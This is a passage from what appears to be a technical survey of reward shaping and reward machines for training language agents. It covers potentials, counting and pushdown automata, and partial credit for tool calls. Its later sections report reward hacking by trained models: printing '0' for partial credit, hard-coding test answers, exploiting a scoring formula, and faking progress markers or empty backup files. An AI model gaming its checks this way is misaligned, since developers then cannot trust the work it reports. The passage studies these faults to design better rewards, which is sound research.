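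With these numbers, an agent in the four-state machine can earn more by repeating a cycle than by finishing the task. Making a backup and deleting it takes two steps and earns 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, or 3.8 if the deletion counts as out of order. With 40 tool calls and γ = 1, the agent can do this 20 times and earn 96, or 76 with the penalty, while finishing the task earns at most 29.6. With γ = 0.9, repeating the cycle forever without the penalty has a discounted return of 25.3, slightly more than the 24.1 for finishing in four steps.

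The tasks in *RLAF* probably don't contain such a cycle. Most involve collecting items, apparently with no way to lose one. In Blind Craftsman, the agent alternates between gathering wood and visiting a factory, but it needs three tools, so the machine has to count them and each trip should move it forward. Alinejad and colleagues found that the baseline learned more slowly than the better of their two variants but performed stably.

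A potential on machine states removes the profit from the cycle. The shaping reward is

γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

where u and u′ are the machine states before and after the step. If the four states have potentials of 0, 5, 10 and 15 and γ is 1, making the backup still earns 5, but deleting it costs 5. The round trip then loses 0.2 because of the step penalty. The corrected MiniGrid machine that GPT-4o wrote did the same when it took back 0.1 for a dropped key. With γ = 1, a developer can check any set of edge rewards by adding them up around each cycle. If a total is positive, the agent can profit by going around.

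The policy-invariance theorem applies here because Φ(u) is a function of the paired environment and machine states. As before, Φ has to be zero in Accept, in Reject and wherever a turn limit stops the episode.

Some cycles are supposed to earn reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues used a task of patrolling four locations, and they gave a simulated robot 1,000 points for each lap between two places. Those points are the task's own reward, so adding potential differences doesn't remove them.

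### Computing the potential by value iteration

The developer could choose the potentials by hand, but Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, introduced a way to compute them from the machine. The version in the 2020 paper treats the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can trigger any label it likes. The value of a state is then the best discounted reward available from it:

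v(u) = max over labels σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γv(δᵤ(u, σ))]

Value iteration starts with every value at zero and applies this formula to each state in turn, repeating until the values stop changing. Terminal states stay at zero. For the four-state machine with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at Accept, value iteration gives these values.

| Sweep | v(u₀) | v(u₁) | v(u₂) | v(u₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
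| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first sweep, only u₃ has an edge with a positive reward. Each later sweep carries the value back by one edge and multiplies it by 0.9. The edges to Reject and back to u₀ have no effect, because the maximum never selects them.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negatives of these values as the potential, Φ(u) = −v(u), although it would be natural to use the values themselves. The table shows the shaping reward for each sign of the potential, leaving out the machine's own rewards of 1 and −1.

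| What happens | Φ = −v | Φ = v |
|---|---|---|
| Machine moves forward to u₁, u₂ or u₃ | 0 | 0 |
| Machine stays in u₀ | 0.073 | −0.073 |
| Machine stays in u₃ | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Agent deletes the backup in u₁ | 0.154 | −0.154 |
| Agent migrates without a backup | 0.729 | −0.729 |
| Agent submits a working service | 1 | −1 |

With the published sign, the agent gets more immediate reward for an idle step, or for deleting its backup, than for making progress. This doesn't change the best policy. Deleting the backup and making a new one earns 0.154, the same as the discounted reward for two idle steps in u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that the agent still has an incentive to advance, because idling earns more in later states. In their example of an agent that has to take coffee to an office, an idle step earns 0.09 before the agent has the coffee and 0.1 afterwards.

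They also point out that breaking a decoration earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1, even though it ends the coffee task in failure. They can't give bad endings a lower potential, because the theorem requires the same potential at every ending. The positive sign turns this reward, and the rewards for idling and for deleting the backup, into penalties.

### Choosing a potential for language agents

Language-agent training usually sets γ to 1. Value iteration with γ = 1 gives a value of 1 to every state of this machine from which the agent can still succeed, so moving between these states earns no shaping reward. A developer can compute the values with γ = 0.9 and use them in potential differences with γ = 1. The theorem allows this because Φ can be any fixed function as long as the difference uses the training discount. With Φ = v, the three forward steps earn 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1, and a step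 back subtracts what the agent gained. The positive sign is sensible here because Φ = −v would penalize the agent for progress.

Alinejad and colleagues may have made this mistake, at least in print. They describe a second baseline whose potential is higher in states closer to acceptance, but their formula gives the distance to acceptance, which is lower in those states. With the potential at zero at every ending, even this formula would leave the best policy unchanged, so the theorem does not guard against a potential that increases with distance from acceptance.

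When the only positive reward comes at the end, value iteration ranks states by their distance from success. Some researchers base the potential directly on that distance. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) counts the edges between the current state and the goal, and *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) uses the minimum distance to the accepting state. When the labels are unreliable, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) averages the potential over the states the machine might be in.

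Both methods treat every edge as equally difficult. Making a backup may take one command and getting the tests to pass may take thirty, but each edge changes the value by the same factor. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops the assumption that the agent can trigger any event at will. It models the automaton's transitions as random, uses Bayesian methods to estimate how they behave, and takes the resulting values as the potential.

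### Mixed results from automated shaping

Toro Icarte and colleagues added value-iteration shaping to three learning methods: ordinary Q-learning on pairs of environment and machine states, CRM (which adds imagined experiences for every machine state), and the hierarchical method that learns a policy for each machine transition.

| Environment | Q-learning | CRM | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
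| Office grid world | Better | Better | Worse |
| Crafting grid world | Better | Better | No benefit |
| Moving balls, ten tasks at once | Worse | Worse | Worse |

In the third environment, the agent has to touch coloured balls in a given order, and a neural network estimates the Q-values. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that shaping helps in discrete environments but not in continuous ones. They don't know why it hurt the hierarchical method in the office, where only a few settings made it slightly helpful. Shaping added little computation, raising CRM's running time on one office task from 11.9 to 12.1 seconds.

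The gains in the grid worlds may come mostly from lowering the initial Q-values rather than from guiding the agent through the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues started every Q-value at 2, well above the largest possible return in the coffee task, which is 1. High initial values make untried actions look attractive, so the agent explores until experience brings the estimates down. Because a potential has the same effect as a change in the initial values, using −v amounts to starting at about 1.1 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards. These values are still optimistic but much closer to the true values, so the agent spends less time correcting them. If this is the explanation, the benefit wouldn't carry over to PPO or GRPO, which have no table of optimistic values to correct.

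### Machines that can move backward

If the labelling function reports only achievements, such as a finished backup or a passing test run, the machine never moves back. If the agent breaks the migration while the machine is in u₃, the machine stays there and the agent keeps its credit, as with first-achievement bonuses.

To penalize lost progress, the machine needs events for milestones that have been undone and edges that those events trigger. The labelling function can detect these events because it has access to the environment before and after the command. For example, it outputs "migration broken" when the migration check passed before the command and fails after it. The last column below uses γ = 1 and the values from the earlier table as potentials.

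| From | Event | To | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | Backup deleted | u₀ | −0.081 |
| u₂ | Migration broken, backup still exists | u₁ | −0.09 |
| u₂ | Migration broken, backup gone | u₀ | −0.171 |
| u₃ | Tests fail, migration intact | u₂ | −0.1 |
| u₃ | Migration broken, backup still exists | u₁ | −0.19 |
| u₃ | Migration broken, backup gone | u₀ | −0.271 |

Each broken migration needs two edges because the agent may delete the backup once the migration is complete. If the migration broke later and the machine always returned to u₁, the agent could migrate again without a backup. With these edges, the agent has to make a new backup first.

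This machine needs more information than one that tracks only achievements. The training program can often recognise a finished backup from a single command's output, but any later edit might break the migration, so it has to rerun the state checks after every command. It also has to avoid false alarms, because if a check fails briefly while the database is busy, the agent temporarily loses reward for damage it didn't do.

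### Behaviour trees that react to lost progress

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees and LLMs* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) uses behaviour trees to handle lost progress without drawing edges back to earlier states. A behaviour tree is a structure from robotics that checks a list of subtasks in order at every step and stops at the first incomplete one. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent has to open a room, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If it drops the key on the way to the door, the tree returns to "pick up the key" at the next step, because that subtask is no longer complete.

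Each subtask has one check for whether it is complete and another for whether the agent is near the relevant object. The agent gets a reward when a check becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false. The tree doesn't update the checks of later subtasks until it reaches them again, so some penalties can come late. The tree also limits which actions are available. For example, an agent that still has to reach a door can only turn and move forward.

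ChatGPT-5 wrote the subtasks and checks, and a program called Z3 tested them against a model of the environment. The test caught a false alarm like the one above. The first check for opening a door was true only if the environment reported the door as open. When the agent stood in the doorway, it hid the door, so the check became false and the agent would have lost its reward for walking through. ChatGPT-5 then changed the check to count a hidden door as open.

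Potteiger and colleagues trained agents with PPO on three grid worlds and two tasks for a simulated robot arm, using four random seeds. They compared the tree with a reward for final success alone and with a scheme that rewards each subtask only once. The agents rewarded only for final success almost never completed a task. On a task where the arm moves a block to one of two targets, agents trained with the once-only scheme also had a success rate near zero, while agents trained with the tree succeeded more than 60% of the time, with or without limits on their actions.

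Part of that gap may arise because the agents lack memory. Under the once-only scheme, picking up the block earns a reward the first time and nothing the second, although both situations look the same to the agent. A language agent can usually see in its transcript that it has already reached a milestone, so this problem would probably affect it less.

Penalizing losses didn't consistently help. Potteiger and colleagues moved agents trained on one of the grid worlds to a realistic drone simulator and tested them in 100 episodes. In the version with random setbacks, an agent carrying a key had a 5% chance of dropping it at each step.

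| Reward | Success, no random setbacks | Success, random setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 0% | 0% |
| Each subtask once | 5% | 57% |
| Behaviour tree | 94% | 45% |
| Behaviour tree with limited actions | 97% | 94% |

With random setbacks, where reacting to lost progress should matter most, the tree did worse than the once-only scheme unless it also limited the agent's actions. The once-only agents did far better with setbacks than without them, which is hard to explain except as variation between training runs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which reward is better, though limiting the agent's actions seems to have made the results more reliable.

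Trees are also easier to extend. Adding a subtask to a tree requires one more branch, whereas a comparable hierarchical reward machine needs new edges back to the earlier states, and more of them as the number of subtasks grows. For three subtasks, though, the hierarchical machine is smaller, with 24 edges compared with 36 in the small machines that make up the tree.

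## Unordered checklists and counted milestones

Reward machines grow quickly when an agent can complete the parts of a task in any order, but many checklists don't need a machine. If state checks can determine at any moment whether each item is complete, the number of complete items is a function of the environment state, and a potential function can use it. The four checks on the web service work this way, whatever order the agent satisfies them in.

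Since the role of a reward machine is to supply memory, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, a checklist needs one only for items that leave no trace a program can read later. Suppose the operator wants the agent to read ten log files before it changes anything. Reading a file usually leaves nothing for a state check to find, so the training program has to record which files the agent has read. If seven of ten items leave a trace and three don't, the machine only has to remember those three. (First-achievement bonuses also need memory for any item that the agent can undo.)

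### One state for each possible set of completed items

If the agent may read the ten log files in any order, the reward machine needs a separate state for each possible set of files already read, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If two sets differ, one of them includes a file, say file 3, that the other lacks. When the agent then reads every file missing from the set with file 3, it completes the checklist if it started from that set, but still hasn't read file 3 if it started from the other. A machine that used the same state for both sets would have to reward the agent in both cases or in neither.

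Ordering constraints make the machine smaller because they rule out some sets of completed items. In general, the machine needs one state for each set that contains all the prerequisites of its members.

| Rule for the ten files | States | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | 1,024 | 2¹⁰ |
| One index file first, then the other nine in any order | 513 | 1 + 2⁹ |
| Two servers with five files each, oldest first on each server | 36 | 6 × 6 |
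| One fixed order | 11 | 10 + 1 |

The agent has read between zero and five files on each of the two servers. Any count on one server can occur with any count on the other, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible combinations.

A developer could shrink the machine from 1,024 states to 11 by choosing an order for the agent, but that might exclude the best way of doing the task. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, describe an agent that has to build a bridge in a game like Minecraft. It can take wood and iron to a factory, or wood and grass to a toolshed, and it can collect the materials in either order. The best choice depends on what is nearby. Their method finds all the partially ordered plans that reach the goal and builds one machine that accepts any of them. They prove that the best policy for this machine gets at least as much reward as the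 best policy for a machine based on a single plan, and their agents also got more reward in three crafting tasks. However, the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of available actions.

Machine size matters less for language agents than you might expect from these numbers. Ten yes-or-no variables hold the same information as 1,024 states, and a few lines of code can update them. GRPO uses only the resulting reward. Size is a problem when a person or a language model has to write out the transition table, or when an algorithm learns separate values for each machine state. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that learns this way may also have to explore up to N! orders of N items to find the best one, which is about 3.6 million orders for ten items.

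### When a count is enough

If the items are interchangeable, the machine can count them. Suppose the agent has to process ten refund requests, and each request leaves the queue once the agent has processed it. A machine with 11 states is enough, one for each number of processed requests from zero to ten.

The same machine fails for the log files because the agent could read one file ten times. Counting works for refunds only because the queue prevents repetition. A labelling function could report each file only the first time the agent reads it, but it would then need to record which files the agent had read, and that record would have the same 1,024 possible states.

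"At least k" rules also come in two versions, one that counts events and one that counts distinct items. A machine needs four states to check that the agent has processed at least three refunds. To check that the agent has read at least three different log files out of ten, the machine needs a separate state for each set of files read so far, until the agent reads a third. That takes 1 state for the empty set, 10 for the sets of one file, 45 for the sets of two and 1 for "three or more", or 57 in total. Checking for at least seven of the ten files takes 849 states.

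An "exactly k times" rule needs a state for each count from zero to k and one more for "too many". If the agent must send a customer exactly one notice, the machine has to distinguish none, one and more than one. It also has to delay the reward until the agent submits its work, because the agent could still send a second notice. With an "at least" rule, the machine can give the reward as soon as the agent reaches the threshold.

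A finite machine cannot track a count that has no fixed limit, such as the one needed for the earlier rule about deleting exactly as many backups as the agent made. Even with a limit of 40 tool calls, the developer needs a state for each possible count and a new machine for each new limit. Researchers have proposed several extensions that let the developer avoid writing out all these states.

### Numeric, agenda and coupled machines

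Levina and colleagues define three kinds of machine for unordered tasks. In their example, an agent on a grid has to fetch boxes one at a time and bring each to a station.

A numeric reward machine uses a whole-number variable that can only decrease, here the number of boxes left to collect. Its transitions depend on whether the variable has just fallen, has reached its target or has stayed the same. Two non-terminal states are enough for any number of boxes, one for fetching a box and one for taking it to the station. This saves the designer work but doesn't help the agent learn. The agent is in the same machine state with five boxes left as with one, so what it learns at one stage overwrites what it learned at another. A program therefore has to expand the numeric machine into an ordinary one before training, and the ordinary one grows exponentially.

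An agenda reward machine labels each state with the remaining subtasks, the current objective and the number of transitions from the start, and merges states that have the same label. With two boxes, the machine is in the same state while the agent carries the last box to the station, whichever box the agent fetched first. The machine still needs at least one state for each set of remaining boxes.

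A coupled reward machine splits each state in which the agent has a choice into one state per remaining subtask, and treats the agent as being in all of them at once. The agent can then learn one policy for each box and one for the station, so the number of policies grows linearly with the number of boxes. To choose the next box, the agent compares estimates of the number of steps to the end of the whole task. In the paper's example, the estimate is 10 steps starting with box 2 and 12 starting with box 1, so the agent starts with box 2. The table of estimates still grows exponentially, because it has an entry for each combination of a set of remaining boxes and a next box from that set. Ten boxes need 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 entries, but each entry is a single number rather than a policy.

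Levina and colleagues compared this method with two versions of Q-learning on pairs of environment and machine states, one of which also used imagined experiences for other machine states. They tested the methods on grids with two to eight boxes, office deliveries, and a simulation in which the agent touches moving balls. The agent learned fastest with the coupled machine in all three settings. With more than five boxes, the ordinary machines required more memory than was available.

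The box task also exposed a weakness of imagined experiences. A box disappears from the grid once the agent collects it. If the training program then generates an imagined experience in which the agent has not yet collected the box, the agent walks over an empty square and seems to learn that no box was ever there. The same could happen with a language agent that has already processed a refund request.

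### Counting reward automata

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add counters to a finite machine. Each transition can add a fixed number to a counter or subtract one from it, and can depend on whether the counter is zero, but not on its exact value. In their main example, an agent on a grid has to visit the letter A some number of times N, then B once, then C exactly N times. N varies between episodes. The automaton needs only two non-terminal states:

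- In the initial state, each A adds 1 to the counter, and B leads to the next state.
- In that state, each C subtracts 1. When the counter reaches zero, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

An automaton for the backup rule would similarly add 1 for each new backup, subtract 1 for each deletion, and reward a submission only when the counter is zero. It would still reward an agent that kept its own backup and deleted an older one, because a counter doesn't record which items it has counted.

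Learning can still be slow, because every counter's value becomes part of the agent's state. With at most 40 steps and changes of 1, one counter has 41 possible values and two have 1,681 combinations. Bester and colleagues also adapt the method of imagined experiences, which must now cover all these combinations after each step.

On a version of the letter task, agents with the counting automaton needed fewer interactions than agents with reward machines, averaged over 40 trials. This is partly due to how the comparison was set up, because one automaton covers every N, while the other methods needed a separate machine and policy for each N. The saving in size is clearer in an office task where the agent collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee for each and delivers everything. The automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters, however many letters there are, while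 the equivalent reward machine grows with the maximum number of letters. On a task that required no counting, the two methods learned about equally fast, because they are the same method without counters.

### Pushdown reward machines

A counter can check that an agent has undone five changes but not that it undid them in reverse order. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent entry. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, it removes the most recent entry each time the agent makes the opposite move. A language agent that temporarily disables several services might similarly have to restart them in reverse order.

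A single stack is more expressive than one counter but less expressive than two. The number of stack states the agent must distinguish depends on how much of the stack it sees. With four directions and up to ten moves, there are about 1.4 million possible states if the agent sees the whole stack. If it sees only the top entry, there are five, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. The top entry is enough for the maze, since it determines the next move on the way back.

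Other tasks require the agent to see deeper into the stack. In one test, the stack held one to five paint stains, and the agent had to request the right amount of soap. Only an agent that saw all five entries learned the best policy. To check whether a partial view is enough, Varricchione and colleagues compute the value of every state with a bounded stack, then check that states with the same visible entries have the same value and best actions. This requires a model of the environment, which developers of language agents rarely have.

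The agent that saw only the top entry of the stack learned mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares. An agent that saw the whole stack learned only the 5 × 5 mazes, as did one with a counting automaton. The counting automaton had an additional handicap because it stored the path as one enormous number, and updating that number took so many operations that episodes probably ran out of time.

In another task, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then touch other balls in an order that depended on the earlier ones. On the larger of two maps, PPO learned the task when the agent could see the machine state and the top of the stack. PPO with a recurrent network, which could in principle have stored the sequence, failed to learn it. This result supports showing the machine's memory to the agent, although a language agent may need this less than a recurrent network does because it can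 reread its transcript.

### Machines that store values from events

Sometimes the agent learns the required count during the task. For example, a database query may show that an outage affected seven customers, and the agent then has to notify all seven. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language designed for checking running software. A specification in this language can store a value from an event and use it later. In one example, an agent that moves north by some distance must next move south by the same distance. After each event, the monitor rewrites the specification to describe what still has to happen, and the rewritten specification serves as the machine state.

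The number of such states can be infinite, in which case Q-learning with a table is not guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues kept the number finite in their experiments. In a variant of the letter task, visiting A once revealed a number N between 1 and 10, and the agent later had to visit D that many times. Their agents learned the task for every tested N. Agents with counting automata failed when N was above 3, but only because the researchers had not defined events for those numbers. For N from 1 to 3, the counting automaton with imagined experiences learned faster.

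In another comparison, with N fixed at 1, the agent learned reliably only when it could see the monitor's state, because otherwise the same move to the letter C could lead to success or failure depending on events it couldn't see.

A counting automaton can use a single counter to tell whether an event has happened at least M times, provided the designer knows M in advance. Its first transition sets the counter according to M, and each later event subtracts 1, so zero means the agent has reached the threshold. Donnelly and colleagues also argue that the automaton needs M separate states or counters because its transitions can test only for zero, but counting down requires only that test. Stored values do have an advantage when M first appears during the episode.

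### Tool calls that depend on earlier calls

Language agents often have partially ordered tasks because one tool call needs the output of another. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*, train models on travel-booking tools with stored responses from a real booking service. To find the price of a rental car, for instance, the agent has to look up the coordinates of a hotel, search for cars near it and then request the price for one of those cars. Each task comes with a reference solution of n calls and a graph of the dependencies between them. Part of the reward is

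(1/n) Σ mᵢ × Π [μ(j) < μ(i)]

Here mᵢ is 1 if the agent called the function in step i and 0 otherwise, and μ(i) is the position of the agent's first call to that function. The product runs over the direct prerequisites j of step i, and each bracket is 1 if the prerequisite came earlier and 0 if it came later or never. A step therefore earns 1/n if the agent called the functions for all its direct prerequisites before first calling the step's own function.

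A reward machine for the rental-car task has four states, one for each number of completed steps. Suppose it gives 1/3 for each step forward and ignores calls that come too early. The table compares the two rewards.

| Calls, in order | Cheng and colleagues' formula | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, cars, price | 1 | 1 |
| Price, hotel, cars, price | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cars, price, hotel | 0.67 | 0.33 |
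| Cars, price | 0.33 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent requests a price too early and then does everything correctly. The formula uses only the first price request, so the agent can't regain the lost credit, but the machine rewards the recovery. In the last two rows, the formula gives credit for the price request because a car search came before it, even though the search lacked its own prerequisite. Fu and colleagues' shortcutting rule would give full credit in the last row if the price was correct.

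The formula is also equivalent to a finite machine. For each of the n steps, the machine only has to track whether the agent hasn't called the function, called it in time or called it too early, so 3ⁿ states are always enough. Computing the formula from the finished transcript avoids building that machine. However, the published definition mishandles repeated functions. If a task requires searches for activities in both Tokyo and Osaka, the definition matches both steps to the first search, so one search could earn credit for both.

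The formula checks only function names. A separate reward averages the quality of the agent's calls, including their parameters and whether they run. Cheng and colleagues weight the two parts equally and train with GRPO. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained and tested on the same 100 queries. The score is the share of turns completed correctly before the first mistake.

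| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.5% |
| Call quality only | 32.2% |
| Order of calls only | 37.5% |
| Both | 52.1% |

When trained only on the reward for order, the model learned to call the right functions in the right order, but only about half its calls matched the reference solution. When trained only on the reward for call quality, it made good individual calls but stopped coordinating them. An agent can get the maximum call-quality reward by making one perfect call and stopping.

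These figures are weak evidence of performance on new tasks because the training and test queries were the same. When Cheng and colleagues trained the model on synthetic queries and tested it on 1,000 different queries, its score rose from 34.4% to 36.4% in the best run and fell in several other runs. An older 7-billion-parameter model gained more, from 13.4% to 25.8%. The ablation doesn't test a reward given only for complete success, so it doesn't show how much partial credit helped.

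Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, use nearly the same formula with 20 live tool servers and point out that it encourages unnecessary calls. Each extra call may match another step of the reference solution and costs nothing. The rental-car machine has the same weakness, because it ignores calls that don't move it forward. Their solution is a budget B of one and a half times the number of reference calls, rounded up, and a penalty proportional to

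max(0, calls − B) / B

A task with four reference calls has a budget of six calls, which leaves some room for exploration. Removing this budget lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about nine points. With the full reward, all four models improved on all three benchmarks, but unevenly. On a test of multi-turn function calling, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 10.2 points, while two 8-billion-parameter models gained less than one.

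*ParaAgent* (2026) limits partial credit differently. It treats a tool as ready once all the tools it depends on have succeeded in earlier turns, but multiplies the planning reward by the final-answer reward, limited to between 0 and 1. An agent therefore earns no planning reward for a well-ordered plan that leads to a wrong answer. The drawback is that this part of the reward can't distinguish between failed attempts.

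None of these formulas reduces credit when a completed step later goes wrong. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a dependency graph whose conditions can be verified, broken or repaired. It reduces the credit for any verified condition that depends on an unresolved error, and bases the reward on changes in total credit. If the web-service agent broke the migration, it would also lose some credit for work that depended on it. Repairing the migration would clear the error, but the migration would not count as complete again until the agent had new evidence that it worked.

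## Checks that pass when the milestone has not been reached

Potential functions and reward machines both depend on programs that can be wrong. Suppose the web-service developer checks for a backup by looking for the file backup.sql. If the disk is full, the backup command may create the file but write nothing to it, and the check will still pass. This is a false positive, a check that passes when the agent hasn't reached the milestone. A test suite gives a false positive when it accepts a wrong patch, and a labelling function gives one when it reports an event that didn't happen. A false negative is a check that fails even though the agent has reached the milestone.

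Some false positives are random. For example, a health page may occasionally answer from a cache while the service is down, whatever the agent does. Others let the agent earn reward without doing the work, for example by creating an empty backup.sql. An agent that happens to do this once gets a higher reward, so training makes it do so more often, and a false-positive rate measured before training can be far too low by the end.

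### How an error affects the return

Let Φ be the true progress score and Φ̂ the score computed from the checks. If the potential is set to zero wherever the episode ends, the policy-invariance theorem applies to Φ̂ as well as Φ, so errors in Φ̂ can slow learning but can't change the best policy. If the errors are random, the training program should read the checks once after each command and use that reading both as the new score for this step and as the old score for the next. If it reads them separately for each use, the two readings may differ, and the difference adds noise to the return.

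The theorem doesn't guarantee that the task's own reward is correct. If the final success check accepts a broken service, breaking the service may be the best policy, with or without shaping.

If the terminal potential is retained, the return includes the error in the last score. Suppose the measured potential Φ̂ is within ε of the true potential Φ in every state. Apart from the error in the starting state, which is the same for every policy, replacing Φ with Φ̂ changes a policy's expected return by the average of Φ̂ − Φ over its final states. This average is between −ε and ε, so the difference between two policies' returns changes by at most 2ε. The policy that scores best under Φ̂ is therefore at most 2ε worse under Φ than the best policy. If the checks give only false positives, Φ̂ − Φ is never negative and the bound is ε. With four checks worth 0.25 each, one check that the agent can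 fake could make the chosen policy's true return up to 0.25 lower than the best policy's.

Random errors do less harm when the program reads each check once, at the end. If a check passes falsely with probability f and fails falsely with probability m, its average result is

f + (1 − f − m) × (true result)

Let f be the rate at which a check passes when its milestone has not been reached, and m the rate at which it fails when the milestone has been reached. If all checks have the same f and m, false passes add the same constant to every policy's average measured progress, and the differences between policies are multiplied by 1 − f − m. With f at 2% and m at 5%, the differences shrink by 7% and the policies keep their order. If the rates differ between checks, the less reliable checks in effect have less weight in the average.

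Random errors still add noise to training, and GRPO can amplify it. Suppose eight attempts at a four-check task all fail to reach any milestone. With a 2% false-positive rate, at least one of the 32 checks passes in about 48% of such groups. If only one attempt has a false pass, it gets an advantage of about 2.65, however small the reward for that check.

### Errors that last

With a first-achievement bonus, a small error rate can grow into a large one. A check with a 2% false-positive rate gives the correct result on 98% of readings. If the program reads it at 50 turns and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

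1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The agent keeps the bonus from that false pass. Under the current-state rule, it loses the bonus at the next correct reading, so only an error in the last reading affects the return.

| Turns | Chance of a false bonus | Chance of a false pass in the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% |

The bonus also gives the agent a reason to waste time, because every idle turn is another chance for the check to pass by mistake. Rewarding new highs in a progress score has the same weakness, since the highest of many noisy readings is usually higher than the true score.

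If the errors are independent, the developer can rerun a check whenever it first passes and give the bonus only if it passes again. This lowers the chance of a false bonus over 50 turns from 64% to about 2%. Rerunning the check doesn't help with an empty backup file, which passes every time.

Reward machines also carry errors forward, because each state depends on the previous one. If the labelling function labels an empty file as a backup, the backup machine moves to u₁, where migration is allowed. It stays there unless a later label sends it back to u₀, so the agent can earn the full reward without making a usable backup. If the labelling function fails to detect a real backup, the machine stays in u₀, and an agent that made a backup receives a penalty for migrating.

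Zeroing the potential of the final machine state doesn't fix this, because the same labels also determine the machine's own reward. The developer could use the machine only to calculate the zeroed potential, and base the success reward on a separate check of the final state. Wrong labels then couldn't change the best policy, but the reward would no longer enforce the backup rule.

### Programs that print "0"

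In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) saw a model exploit partial credit. They used GRPO to train small models to write programs in less common languages, such as Lua and Fortran. A program normally earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. In one experiment with Lua, they also gave 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer.

During training, the amount of this partial reward the models received grew faster than the amount they received for full solutions. They often introduced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that just printed "0". The table shows how often the trained models solved a problem in one try.

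| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions only | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With partial credit, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With partial credit, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The Codeforces results are stronger evidence than the LiveCodeBench results. Two other runs that seem to have used the same settings without partial credit scored 19.9% and 21.6% on LiveCodeBench, so much of the gap on that benchmark could be variation between runs.

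The programs that earned 0.2 did run, so the check worked, but running should not have counted as progress. Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem with probability q, crashes with probability c, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer. Its average reward is q + 0.2(1 − q − c), while printing "0" reliably earns 0.2. Printing "0" therefore earns more on average whenever q is less than c/4. For example, a model that crashes in 60% of attempts and succeeds in 10% would earn more by printing "0".

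Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used groups of 32 attempts, so one program that prints "0" among 31 that crash gets an advantage of about 5.6, the same as a correct solution would get in its place. They also tried rewarding programs that passed only the example tests shown in the prompt, and the models learned to hard-code the answers to those tests. They decided to reward only full solutions.

### Progress markers that the agent doesn't write

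In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) tried to prevent this kind of cheating when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs for machine-learning competitions. A program that produces no valid submission gets −10, plus 0.1 for each progress marker in its output, such as "loaded data". A program that produces a valid submission gets its competition score instead, which is usually between −1 and 1.

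After the agent writes a program, a separate, frozen copy of the original model inserts the print statements for the markers. The researchers argue that an agent that wrote its own markers would learn to print them without doing the work. They give this as their reason for the design, not as an experimental result. A program can still print a marker without reaching the milestone, because the agent writes the code around the markers. For example, it could load an empty file and still reach the line that prints "loaded data".

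The scale of the rewards limits what an agent can gain by faking markers. If there are five markers, faking all of them raises the reward from −10 to −9.5, while even a poor valid submission earns about −1. An honest attempt is better on average if it has more than about a 6% chance of producing a valid submission.

The competition score also had a loophole. In one task, the agent had to find the phrase that expresses a tweet's sentiment. It learned to skip machine learning, write out the competition's scoring formula, and search each test tweet for the best phrase. The researchers attribute this to the lack of reward for intermediate steps.

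Before training, Yang and colleagues had a language model audit the terminal tasks in *T1*, which reward each passing assertion. The model rejected tasks with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution or tests too weak to confirm the goal. It accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline. The researchers then repaired 6,875 tasks by rewriting only the instructions, and audited them again. Rewriting instructions can reveal a hidden requirement, but it leaves any weak tests unchanged.

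It's unclear how much this filtering improved the trained agent. After 70 updates, the agent trained on the filtered tasks scored 25.5 on the benchmark of longer tasks, and one trained on a larger, unfiltered set scored 25.4.

### Faulty checks in agent benchmarks

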